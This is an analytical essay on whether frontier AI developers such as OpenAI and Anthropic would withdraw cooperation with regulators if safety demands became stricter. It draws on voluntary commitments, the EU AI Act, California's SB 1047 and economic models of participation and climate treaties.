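# Whether frontier AI developers would withdraw cooperation if safety demands were stricter

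## The argument for asking only what developers will accept

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, governments and outside advocates have asked them for many kinds of safety measures, from tests before a model's release to limits on training. The companies will probably sign up to mild demands. Stricter demands would reduce risk further if the companies met them, but they may refuse and also withdraw cooperation they had been giving voluntarily.

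Strictness means how much a demand burdens a developer through expense, delay, liability or lost control over its own decisions. Cooperation means anything a developer gives that it could refuse or resist, including access to its models, information, a signature, compliance and political support. Withdrawal means taking cooperation back, or refusing it, in response to a demand.

The demands take four main forms. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law doesn't require a company to make or keep. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made such commitments to the Biden White House. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), they agreed to internal and external tests before release and to sharing information with governments, but they didn't need outside approval to release a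 model, and they had to report risks such as bias but not remove them. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. One early type is the responsible scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines it as a policy that specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous. A testing agreement gives a government body access to models. The US standards agency NIST announced two in August 2024, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The fourth form is law, which a public authority can enforce.

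### The four premises

The case for keeping a demand mild can be set out in four steps.

1. Oversight needs things that developers can refuse, such as model access, information and early adoption of safeguards.
2. Developers refuse more as demands get stricter, and the point of refusal lies within the range of demands now under debate.
3. What developers refuse, governments cannot obtain by law in time.
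4. What mild terms keep is worth more than what stricter terms would add.

Suppose developers are sure to accept mild terms, which reduce risk by an amount M. Strict terms would reduce it by a larger amount S, and developers accept them with probability p. If they refuse, the government can still reduce risk by L through legislation. Asking for strict terms is expected to reduce risk more when pS + (1 − p)L exceeds M, that is, when p exceeds (M − L)/(S − L). With invented values of 40 for M, 100 for S and zero for L, the drafter should ask for strict terms unless the chance of acceptance is below 40%. If legislation could supply 30, the threshold falls to about 14%, and if it could supply more than 40, strict terms are the better choice however likely developers are to refuse. Someone can therefore agree that developers would probably refuse strict terms, but reject the conclusion that the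 drafter should ask only for what they will accept, because they are more hopeful about legislation.

The calculation also assumes that a drafter whose strict terms are refused cannot go back and settle for the mild ones. If a refusal only reopens the bargaining, asking for more does little more than delay agreement. So premise 2 has to mean that a strict demand loses cooperation that a mild one would have secured. A case where a developer rejects the strict part but continues to cooperate on everything else does not support the argument.

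### Access by consent

Premise 1 was a fair description of how oversight worked in 2023, when the UK government wanted an independent check on developers but relied on them for access to their models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week before the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) said that developers should not be left "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He announced an AI Safety Institute to do this, but he also said that the effort depended on collaboration with the companies, which had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models".

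The American institute was in the same position. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in mid-2024 that it could begin testing because of commitments from the leading companies. Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024) pointed out that the institute was not a regulator and could only encourage firms to show it their next models. A former adviser to the institute wrote in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that its planned tests were part of a voluntary framework the Biden administration had already negotiated with the companies.

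One can accept all this and draw the opposite conclusion. In November 2023 OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while EU negotiators were still arguing over how far the AI Act should let companies regulate themselves. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, said the episode showed a dependence on a few influential companies, and that this dependence was a reason to regulate, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). On her view, developers can refuse access because of a gap in the law, which lawmakers can close. Premise 1 holds only until they do, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3.

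### Whether the law would come too late

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, put premise 3 most clearly. She told MPs in December 2023 that the next set of models would arrive within six months, whereas a bill took about a year on average (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Meanwhile, companies had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to testing before deployment, and had published their safety policies when she asked them to. In February 2024 she told peers that a statute might be out of date by the time it passed (Communications and Digital Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024).

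In Washington the obstacle was Congress. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) called getting a bipartisan bill to the president's desk "an incredibly difficult task". The White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, concluded from social media that government had to move fast rather than chase the technology, but according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), he also promised to press Congress for the authority to hold companies to account.

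These officials did not think voluntary terms were enough. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Donelan said that every country would eventually have to legislate. In May 2024, as companies joined a further voluntary agreement in Seoul, the US commerce secretary was saying that Congress needed to act (Tri States Public Radio, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"*, 2024). The officials held a short-term version of premise 3, that no law could arrive before the next models did.

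Even the short-term version met objections. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee of MPs, asked Donelan how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only required existing regulators to have regard to the government's own published principles. She answered that it would be peculiar to legislate on that aspect alone. She may well have been right about the drafting, but her answer means that part of the delay came from the government's preference for a broad bill. Sunak had also justified waiting by saying that nobody can write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this ignored a large body of research into how AI works and how to reduce its main risks.

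Later events have weakened the comparison between six months and a year. In July 2025, nineteen months after Donelan's evidence and under a different government, a UK minister told the Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush" an AI bill and that a consultation was still to come (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By Donelan's own estimate, Parliament could have passed a law in that time. If each government declines to start because it cannot finish before the next model is released, premise 3 becomes self-fulfilling.

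### What mild terms are worth

Two essays from October 2023 made a full case for responsible scaling policies, but neither states the whole argument for asking only what developers will accept. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) comes close to premise 4. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was then helping to develop the idea of these policies, guessed that a very good one, well implemented, could cut risk perhaps tenfold. He thought that a durable, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would cut risk further, but that responsible scaling policies "can get most of the benefit" while appealing to people with a wider range of views. He liked that Anthropic's first policy (since rewritten) was concrete, naming test results that would trigger a stricter tier of safeguards. He was less happy that the company could change the policy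 by publishing the change with its board's approval, and would have preferred independent oversight.

Christiano's comparison, however, was with a global pause. He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for stricter regulation, and that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to offer. He thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be imposing rules that would often slow development, for instance by requiring better security before anyone trained a larger model. He backed voluntary policies partly because he expected them to make regulation easier, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make it harder. The argument for mild demands assumes a choice between mild and strict terms, but Christiano saw mild terms as a step toward strict ones.

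So did Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023). Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He called responsible scaling policies a "robustly good compromise", meaning a compromise with people who saw the risk differently from him. Some thought it far-fetched, others manageable, and others less pressing than keeping the United States ahead. He limited his demand to what a broad coalition would support, and did not present developers' consent as the constraint. He thought regulation might take a very long time (premise 3) and should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He answered the worry that company policies would crowd out law by arguing that an industry standard would serve as the minimum where voters and politicians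 wanted more, and that where they did not, a standard that included conditional pauses would be a real gain.

Critics doubted that voluntary terms would deliver what they promised. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said the upheaval at OpenAI showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", and he wanted enforceable rules for the most powerful models. Gary Marcus of New York University wrote in a post on X, quoted by Fortune, that companies cannot really be trusted to regulate themselves when even their internal governance can be deeply conflicted. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) that many tech companies had not lived up to earlier voluntary pledges. METR had advised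 on scaling policies but also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

All of them were giving a lower estimate of M, the value of the mild terms in the arithmetic above. A commenter on Christiano's essay went further, arguing that company policies create a perception of safety without the substance, and so help developers keep scaling and escape accountability. If that is right, M could be negative, and preserving cooperation on those terms would be worth nothing. This claim is stronger than Benifei's and harder to reconcile with the testing access that governments did obtain.

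### Where developers would refuse

The argument fails without premise 2, but none of these people quite stated it. Christiano warned that if the West alone paused large training runs, development might move to laxer jurisdictions, and Karnofsky feared that researchers would leave countries that imposed a pause. Both were writing about where work would go under a halt, which is about the strictest demand possible. Neither said that a developer would shut out testers if a government asked for somewhat more than it was already getting. Karnofsky even thought that a US law stopping training runs above a certain size would probably be good before any international enforcement existed, provided it had broad public support.

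Donelan pointed MPs to industry's reaction to the EU's AI Act. She also told the Communications and Digital Committee that OpenAI and Anthropic had put their international offices in Britain because of its strength in AI innovation, which she linked to its light approach to regulation. This is some evidence that rules affect where companies expand, but weak evidence that a company already in London would close its office or end testing because a statute required the tests it had agreed to.

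There were also signs that developers might accept stricter demands. On the day it signed the White House commitments, Microsoft said it supported licensing for the most capable models, which was much stricter than anything in the document. Donelan herself reported that company leaders were uneasy about marking their own homework. Such statements are easy to make while no bill is before a legislature, so they are not conclusive, but they raise the possibility that developers' decisions don't depend mainly on strictness.

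Competition between firms is one rival explanation. Sunak observed that developers have an incentive to build the best models quickest, and a safeguard that slows one company helps its competitors. On this explanation, a company's response depends on whom a demand binds. It might drop an easy promise that its competitors never made, and accept a demanding rule that covers them all. Premise 2 gives no reason to expect either. Competition can also lead a large company to welcome strict rules because smaller rivals will struggle to afford them; O'Brien and Miller reported that worry among newer firms in July 2023, and Clark raised much the same suspicion with Donelan. Competition and Premise 2 are difficult to separate when a single country legislates, since foreign competitors stay outside the rule and both explanations then predict resistance. They predict different responses when developers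 face the same obligation twice, once alone and once along with their competitors.

The other rival explanation is the attitude of the government in power. Axios noted in 2023 that tech companies had long used voluntary commitments to head off legislation they found onerous. If that is the motive, cooperation should rise when a law looks likely and fall when the threat fades, even if the demand stays the same. Under Premise 2, cooperation should not change in this way. Following one set of developers and one demand through a change of government would test the two explanations.

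Governments' attitudes also shape what they ask for, which complicates the evidence. In March 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK's science and technology select committee, warned that ministers might be delaying an AI safety bill to align with the Trump administration. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the bill would have made companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. If Onwurah was right, the government set aside a strict demand without any developer having to refuse it. A long run of mild agreements may therefore reflect what governments chose to propose more than the limit of what developers would have accepted. The terms are also not always public. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes a later US framework whose details only the participating companies can see, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government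 asked for, or what it left out to keep the companies involved.

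## Forms of withdrawal and when a threat is credible

A developer that objects to a safety demand can respond in at least six ways, including leaving the jurisdiction. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Hirschman (1978) used "exit" for taking one's business elsewhere and "voice" for staying and complaining. Leaving a jurisdiction is exit, withholding a product from it is partial exit, and lobbying and lawsuits are voice. A company can also decline to sign an agreement, give testers less access or quietly disobey a rule. These responses fit neither term well, because the company still does business in the country and may not complain at all.

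| Form | Cost to the company | Cost to the public | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a jurisdiction (ending sales and operations there) | All profit from that market, along with contracts and staff | Loss of products, jobs and taxes; regulators lose most of their hold on the company | Slowly, because customers and staff have gone elsewhere |
| Withholding a product (staying, but not releasing one model or feature) | Sales of that product | Users wait or turn to competitors | Easily; the company can release it at any time |
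| Declining to sign a voluntary agreement | Some goodwill, and any legal convenience that signing brings | No public promise to hold the company to | Easily; the company can sign later |
| Narrowing testers' access (later, shorter or shallower tests) | Very little, apart from the testers' free expertise | Dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release | Easily for the next model, but not for one already on sale |
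| Fighting a rule by lobbying or lawsuit | Fees, staff time and political goodwill | Delay, and perhaps a weaker rule or none | The company can stop at any time, but a court ruling or repeal lasts |
| Quiet non-compliance | Nothing until a regulator notices, then fines and lost trust | The risk continues while people believe the rule is working | The company can start complying at once, but cannot undo harm |

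Withholding a product is different from leaving a market. A company that delays a new model in one country still has customers there and still answers to its regulators. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU, and holding back a single product would not have carried out that threat.

Premise 1 depends on testers' access, which is one of the easiest things for a company to withdraw. The company could give testers one week with a model instead of four, or a version with some features missing, and people outside the company might never learn of it.

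Lobbying and lawsuits need separate treatment because a company that sues over a rule may still obey it in the meantime and keep giving testers access to its models. If every hostile lobbying campaign counted as withdrawal, premise 2 would be true almost by definition, since companies fight many rules that they can easily afford to follow. Quiet non-compliance, by contrast, is easy to miss because the company remains a signatory and looks cooperative from outside.

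### The participation constraint

A threat is credible when the company would gain by carrying it out if legislators went ahead anyway. Let P be a company's yearly profit in a jurisdiction before the cost of the rule, C the yearly cost of obeying it, and A the yearly profit from the company's best alternative. The company stays and obeys as long as

P − C ≥ A.

This is the participation constraint. If the only alternative is to leave, A is what the company could earn by moving that market's staff and computing capacity to other markets. That could be substantial when chips are scarce, but the example below sets it at zero.

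A hypothetical firm makes $4bn a year in profit in one jurisdiction, where a new rule would cost it $100m a year. If it complies, it keeps $3.9bn of that profit, and if it leaves, it keeps none, so it stays. The rule would have to cost $4bn a year, forty times as much, before leaving cost the firm no more than staying.

The firm can also stay and disobey. Suppose the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.2bn. A firm that pays the full fine every year still keeps $2.8bn, which is far better than leaving. Obeying would be even better if the fine were certain, but fines rarely are. If the firm thinks its chance of paying the fine is below about 8% (the $100m cost of obeying divided by the $1.2bn fine), it expects to earn more by disobeying. If obeying cost $2bn, it would disobey even if it were sure to pay the fine.

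The result changes if the regulator can also close the market to a firm that disobeys. Defiance then puts the whole $4bn at risk, and a firm that expects closure will obey even the $2bn rule, because it still keeps $2bn. So for rules that cost between $1.2bn and $4bn, the regulator's powers determine whether the firm obeys, though leaving is not its best choice under either set of powers.

Canada behaved much like the firm that stays and disobeys. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and required Canada to cut its own to 6% below their 1990 level. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that Canada's emissions were 30% above that target in 2005 and that the government had given up on meeting it. Canada was still a party to the treaty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a deeper cut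 in the next period, but it also had to approve its own limit for that period, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

The World Trade Organization has a stronger penalty. After a panel ruled against the steel tariffs the United States imposed in 2002, the EU prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett notes that the United States never considered leaving the organisation, which he attributes to the large cuts in trade barriers that members enjoy and could deny to outsiders. A large market gives a regulator similar leverage over an AI developer.

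A regulator's threats have to be credible too. Barrett thinks punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe, and closing a market is close to the most severe penalty a regulator can impose. If hospitals and government departments use a model every day, banning it harms them as well as the developer, so the developer may doubt that the regulator would do it.

Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, set maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, regardless of how much a company earns locally. If the firm in the example made only $1bn in the jurisdiction, the $1.2bn fine would exceed its profit there, and leaving would cost it less than paying. An exit threat is therefore more plausible from a company with a small local business than from one with a large local business.

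Current profit is also a poor measure for AI developers that spend more than they earn while competing for customers, so for them P has to include the profit they expect later. A developer might stay in a country where it is losing money because it expects the market to grow. It might also leave a small but profitable market to warn larger ones against copying that market's rule, which the yearly sum would not predict.

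### Rules on sales and the burden on small firms

Moving offices lets a company escape a rule only if the rule depends on where the company works. Adam Smith, whom Hirschman quotes, thought land was easier to tax than capital partly because land cannot leave the country, whereas the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world". A developer can move its headquarters and many of its researchers but not its customers, so a rule covering every model sold in a country applies wherever the developer is based.

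The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked in a similar way. It limited each country's production and consumption of the chemicals, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A manufacturer would have gained nothing by moving a factory abroad and shipping the chemicals back, because the imports counted toward the consumption limit.

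The comparison is limited because a rule on sales doesn't cover a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside the company. Such a rule is also hard to enforce if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because people in any country can then download them.

Small firms have more reason to leave because some costs, such as security audits and documents for the regulator, can be nearly as high for them as for large firms. In the example, $100m is 2.5% of the large firm's local profit, but a smaller firm that earned $80m there and faced the same bill would lose $20m a year by staying. Its departure would be evidence that the rule was expensive, but legislators could infer little from it about what the frontier developers would do. They could also keep the smaller firm by exempting companies below a certain size.

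### Demands on one company and demands on all

How much a rule costs a company can depend heavily on whether its competitors must follow it too. Suppose a firm earns $4bn in a jurisdiction, and the regulator can close that market to it unless it holds back each new model worldwide for 90 days. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period in 2026.) If only this firm has to wait, competitors release their models first and take its customers. The delay then costs it $5bn, so it leaves the jurisdiction. If its competitors have to wait as well, it doesn't lose customers to them, and the delay costs only $1bn. The firm stays, because it still comes out $3bn ahead.

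The wait is 90 days in both cases, so nobody can judge how strict a demand is from its text alone.

Universal demands can give a firm a reason to leave the jurisdiction. If its competitors are all waiting, a firm that leaves could release its model in the rest of the world 90 days before them. The value of that lead is part of A, the profit from the best alternative. If the lead is worth more than $3bn, the firm leaves after all. Barrett describes a related problem in climate policy, where emission cuts in some countries give carbon-intensive industries elsewhere an advantage, and emissions there rise.

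The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by banning trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, between parties and countries outside the treaty. Parties had a reason to enforce the ban, since it would stop production from moving to outsiders, but the threat worked so well that they never had to. Governments of large markets could similarly threaten, together, to turn away any developer that had skipped the waiting period elsewhere.

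Another device is a minimum participation clause. The IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements* explains that an agreement with such a clause binds nobody until enough parties have ratified it. Developers could similarly promise to wait on condition that four named competitors make the same promise. But the record of conditional offers is discouraging. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that the other industrialised countries in the OECD adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the proposal. At Kyoto the Europeans offered a 15% cut on similar terms and eventually settled for 8%, as Barrett recounts. A developer that says it will accept strict terms if everyone else does may be sincere, but the offer doesn't bind it until the others agree.

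Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement, but what counts as small ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem. Only about five companies count as frontier developers, but even five may be too many to hold one another to a bargain if being first to release a model is valuable enough.

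### Voluntary terms and the chance of a law

If developers sign voluntary agreements to prevent legislation, what they will accept depends on how likely a law is. Segerson and Miceli modeled this situation for polluting firms in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). They followed it with a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), on whether such agreements help or harm the environment.

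When a single firm bargains with the regulator in the 1997 model, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely to follow if there is no agreement. If that probability is high enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

Suppose a law would cost a developer $1bn and the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of passing. Under the participation constraint, the developer will accept voluntary terms costing up to $300m if they remove the threat of the law. If the chance falls to 5%, it will accept no more than $50m.

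Premises 2 and 3 are therefore not independent, because in the model, whether developers refuse strict terms depends partly on whether they expect a law. A government that announces it is in no hurry to legislate, as the UK's did in 2023, makes developers less likely to agree to strict terms. So the government has some control over p, the probability that developers accept strict terms, which is a fixed input in the argument's arithmetic.

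The model fits AI developers badly in some respects. They can influence the probability of a law. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the threatened law and its probability as outcomes to explain, with the probability depending partly on lobbying. In the example above, a developer that lobbies the probability down from 30% to 5% reduces the most it would have to concede by $250m, so a lobbying campaign costing much less than that would be worthwhile. Compliance is also harder to measure. A regulator can measure what comes out of a factory but can't easily tell whether a developer's tests made a disaster less likely, so a developer can sign an agreement that sounds demanding and do little to meet it.

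When several firms face the threat of legislation, each would like the others to make the concessions that prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson studied an industry facing a tax on emissions if it missed a target, and found that some firms would still join an agreement while others stayed out. If AI developers behave the same way, one refusal among several signatures is weak evidence that the terms were too strict, because the company that refused may have been relying on the others to sign.

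A partial agreement is probably worth less in AI than in pollution control. The air gets somewhat cleaner when half an industry cuts its emissions, but if four of five AI developers test their models carefully, the fifth can still release a model that causes a catastrophe.

### Strict treaties and broad treaties

The best theoretical support for mild demands comes from research on treaties. Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract countries, make them comply and require large cuts in emissions, and that improving one of these usually makes the others harder to achieve. In 1994 Barrett had predicted that environmental treaties would be "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", in VoxEU's summary. When the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan made their own ratification conditional on generous credit for the carbon that their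 forests and other sinks absorb. They got it, which increased participation but reduced what the treaty achieved. Adding penalties can also weaken a treaty, because countries that expect to face them may push for weaker obligations.

Stavins and Barrett, in *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, similarly concluded that climate agreements designed to cut emissions cheaply were unlikely to attract many countries, while those that countries would probably implement were poor value for money.

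A treaty needs the consent of every country negotiating it, because no authority stands above them, but a legislature can regulate what a company sells without the company's consent. The treaty comparison, which could be cited in favor of making only mild demands, therefore applies much better to voluntary commitments and to attempts by several governments to agree on common rules for AI than to a national law. Applying it to a national law assumes premise 3, that the legislature cannot act in time.

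Even among countries, there may be less of a trade-off between strict agreements and broad membership than it seems. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off depends on assuming that all members must adopt the same level of policy. If they can adopt different levels, it disappears for a broad class of problems. AI rules can similarly give heavier duties to developers of more capable models. This would bring in smaller firms that could not afford the full set of duties, but it would not satisfy a frontier developer that objected to the strictest level.

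The climate record also shows why participation should not be valued for its own sake. When Barrett wrote, nearly every country belonged to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and all members complied with it, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. Barrett proposed separate but linked agreements for different gases and industries, rather than weaker terms. Each agreement would have the means of enforcement that suited it, because a single agreement covering everything could be no stronger than its hardest-to-enforce part. In AI policy, this would mean negotiating testers' access separately from, say, limits on training, so that a developer's objection to the limits did not put the access at risk.

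### Leaving small markets and lobbying in large ones

Capital flight, in which owners move their money abroad, can make a reform costlier or block it, and so can the threat of it. Hirschman thought it a much weaker weapon in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected owners there to turn to voice, making elaborate efforts to influence public opinion and policy, and to make concessions where reform was plainly necessary. For AI, this predicts that exit threats will be most serious in small markets. In the United States and the EU, developers will mostly fight rules politically while continuing to sell, so counting only departures would miss most of the resistance.

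Hirschman's general theory fits AI developers less well. He later said that his 1970 book on exit and voice had treated exit as generally costless unless loyalty was involved, and voice as typically costly. That makes sense for a shopper, who can switch brands more easily than write a letter of complaint. But for a developer with billions of dollars of sales in a market, leaving costs far more than lobbying. Exit and voice also overlap more than the theory suggests, since a company that threatens to leave usually hopes to change the rule and stay.

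### Two problems of inference

A threat that makes legislators yield is never tested. Suppose companies threaten to leave over ten proposed rules, and four of the threats are genuine. Legislators know something about the companies and yield to the four genuine threats and two bluffs. They pass the other four rules, and the companies stay. Someone who later counted the cases would find four tested threats and no departures, and might conclude that companies always bluff, although 40% of the original threats were genuine. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban would also look like an empty threat to someone who counted only the times countries had imposed it.

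A retreat by legislators does not prove that a company's threat to leave was genuine. Even a company that can easily afford a rule saves money by getting rid of it, so it has a reason to say that it will leave. The company's accounts are better evidence, particularly what it earns in the market and what the rule would have cost it.

The other problem is that legislators have often softened laws before passing them. If companies object to a provision and legislators weaken it until the companies can accept it, later compliance shows only that the weaker version was acceptable. A developer's compliance with an amended AI law is therefore weak evidence of how it would have responded to the first draft, just as countries' perfect compliance with the Framework Convention is weak evidence of how they would have responded to binding cuts. Comparing the drafts helps show which provisions legislators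 removed and whether companies had called them intolerable. Better evidence comes from cases where legislators kept such a provision and the companies had to decide how to respond.

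## Threats to leave a jurisdiction and products withheld from it

OpenAI's May 2023 threat to leave the European Union comes close to such a case. The EU was then negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and a draft provision would have made companies like OpenAI disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Legislators kept a version of that duty, and OpenAI stayed.

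### Two days in May 2023

On 24 May, during a tour of Europe, Sam Altman told an audience at University College London that OpenAI would try to obey the new law. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* (2023). He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. He also told Reuters that the current draft would overregulate, though he had heard it was "going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

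Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied on Thursday that there was no point in speculative threats, and that the rules existed for the security and well-being of citizens and "cannot be bargained". Dragos Tudorache, who was leading the drafting in the European Parliament, told Reuters the same day that he saw no reason for any company to shy away from transparency (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*). Kim van Sparrentak, another member of the Parliament who had worked on the law, said legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies", and that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency, safety and security, its systems were not fit for the European market. The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) also cited a report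 that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels.

On 26 May, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

OpenAI dropped the threat without any visible gain, since nobody in Brussels had announced a concession in the meantime. Altman's intent is less clear. He said OpenAI might be unable to comply, and a company that cannot meet a legal requirement has to stop selling. The Decoder thought he was only stating the obvious, and that OpenAI had never planned to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. But Altman also said he wanted a different definition of a general-purpose AI system, and several legislators took his remarks as pressure.

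OpenAI had already been seeking changes more quietly. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to reconstruct what the company had asked for. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. They worried that general-purpose systems would fall into the Act's "high risk" category, which carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. One official later complained that OpenAI had not said what good regulation would look like.

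Three months later OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that a person could mistake for authentic human work. It also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment, and it wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

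The text that the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 met several of these wishes. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The text dropped the disputed amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave companies that built "foundation models", the large models behind products like ChatGPT, a shorter list of duties, which included risk assessments and the copyright disclosure.

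The London threat is unlikely to have caused these changes. OpenAI had asked for them eight months before, Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, and the Parliament's negotiators had agreed on their draft earlier in May. The white paper is better evidence for premise 2 than the threat is, because it shows OpenAI resisting strict terms when it was not addressing the public. However, OpenAI resisted by commenting on a draft, and it continued to deal with the officials it was lobbying. On 31 March 2023, it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission.

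OpenAI has expanded in the EU since then. It announced an office in Dublin in September 2023 and later opened others in Paris and Munich. The final AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and OpenAI signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice in 2025. This outcome fits the participation constraint, since complying cost OpenAI far less than giving up the European market would have. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have responded to the original high-risk category, because legislators had already dropped that category for general-purpose models.

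### Threats to leave California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, so the state could lose the companies themselves as well as access to their products. In 2024 its legislature considered SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, and opponents predicted that companies would leave. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include OpenAI, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that tech companies would flee the state, "taking their tax revenue with them". Encina Advisors, a consultancy, concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industries would shut down or move, according to *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes*.

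Some companies themselves talked about having to leave California to avoid the bill's provisions, according to Chase DiFeliciantonio, who covered the bill for the San Francisco Chronicle and spoke in Marketplace's *The AI safety bill dividing Silicon Valley* (2024). When he asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, about this, Wiener didn't believe it and said the industry had made the same argument against every tech bill he had introduced.

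Anthropic's Dario Amodei didn't believe the threats to leave California over SB 1047 either. In August 2024, on the Econ 102 podcast episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024), he pointed out that the bill covered any company that did business or deployed models in California, so moving a headquarters would not avoid it. "That's just theater. That's just negotiating leverage," he said of the threats, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Nation (2024) had made the same point two weeks earlier.

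Amodei's view deserves some weight because Anthropic is based in San Francisco and would have faced the choice itself. He was not neutral, since Wiener had accepted many of Anthropic's amendments and the company had come to see the bill as more good than bad. But anyone could check his reason against the bill's text, and it means that moving offices out of California would not have exempted a company. A company could still have avoided the bill by refusing to serve Californians, but it would have lost access to the world's fifth-largest economy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no company had to choose between complying and withdrawing.

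In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. The issue was charity law. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted investors to be able to hold ordinary shares in its business, which required that the attorneys general of California and Delaware not object. A $19bn funding deal depended on the restructuring (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI denied having any plans to leave, and Bisnow, a property news site, noted that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of office space.

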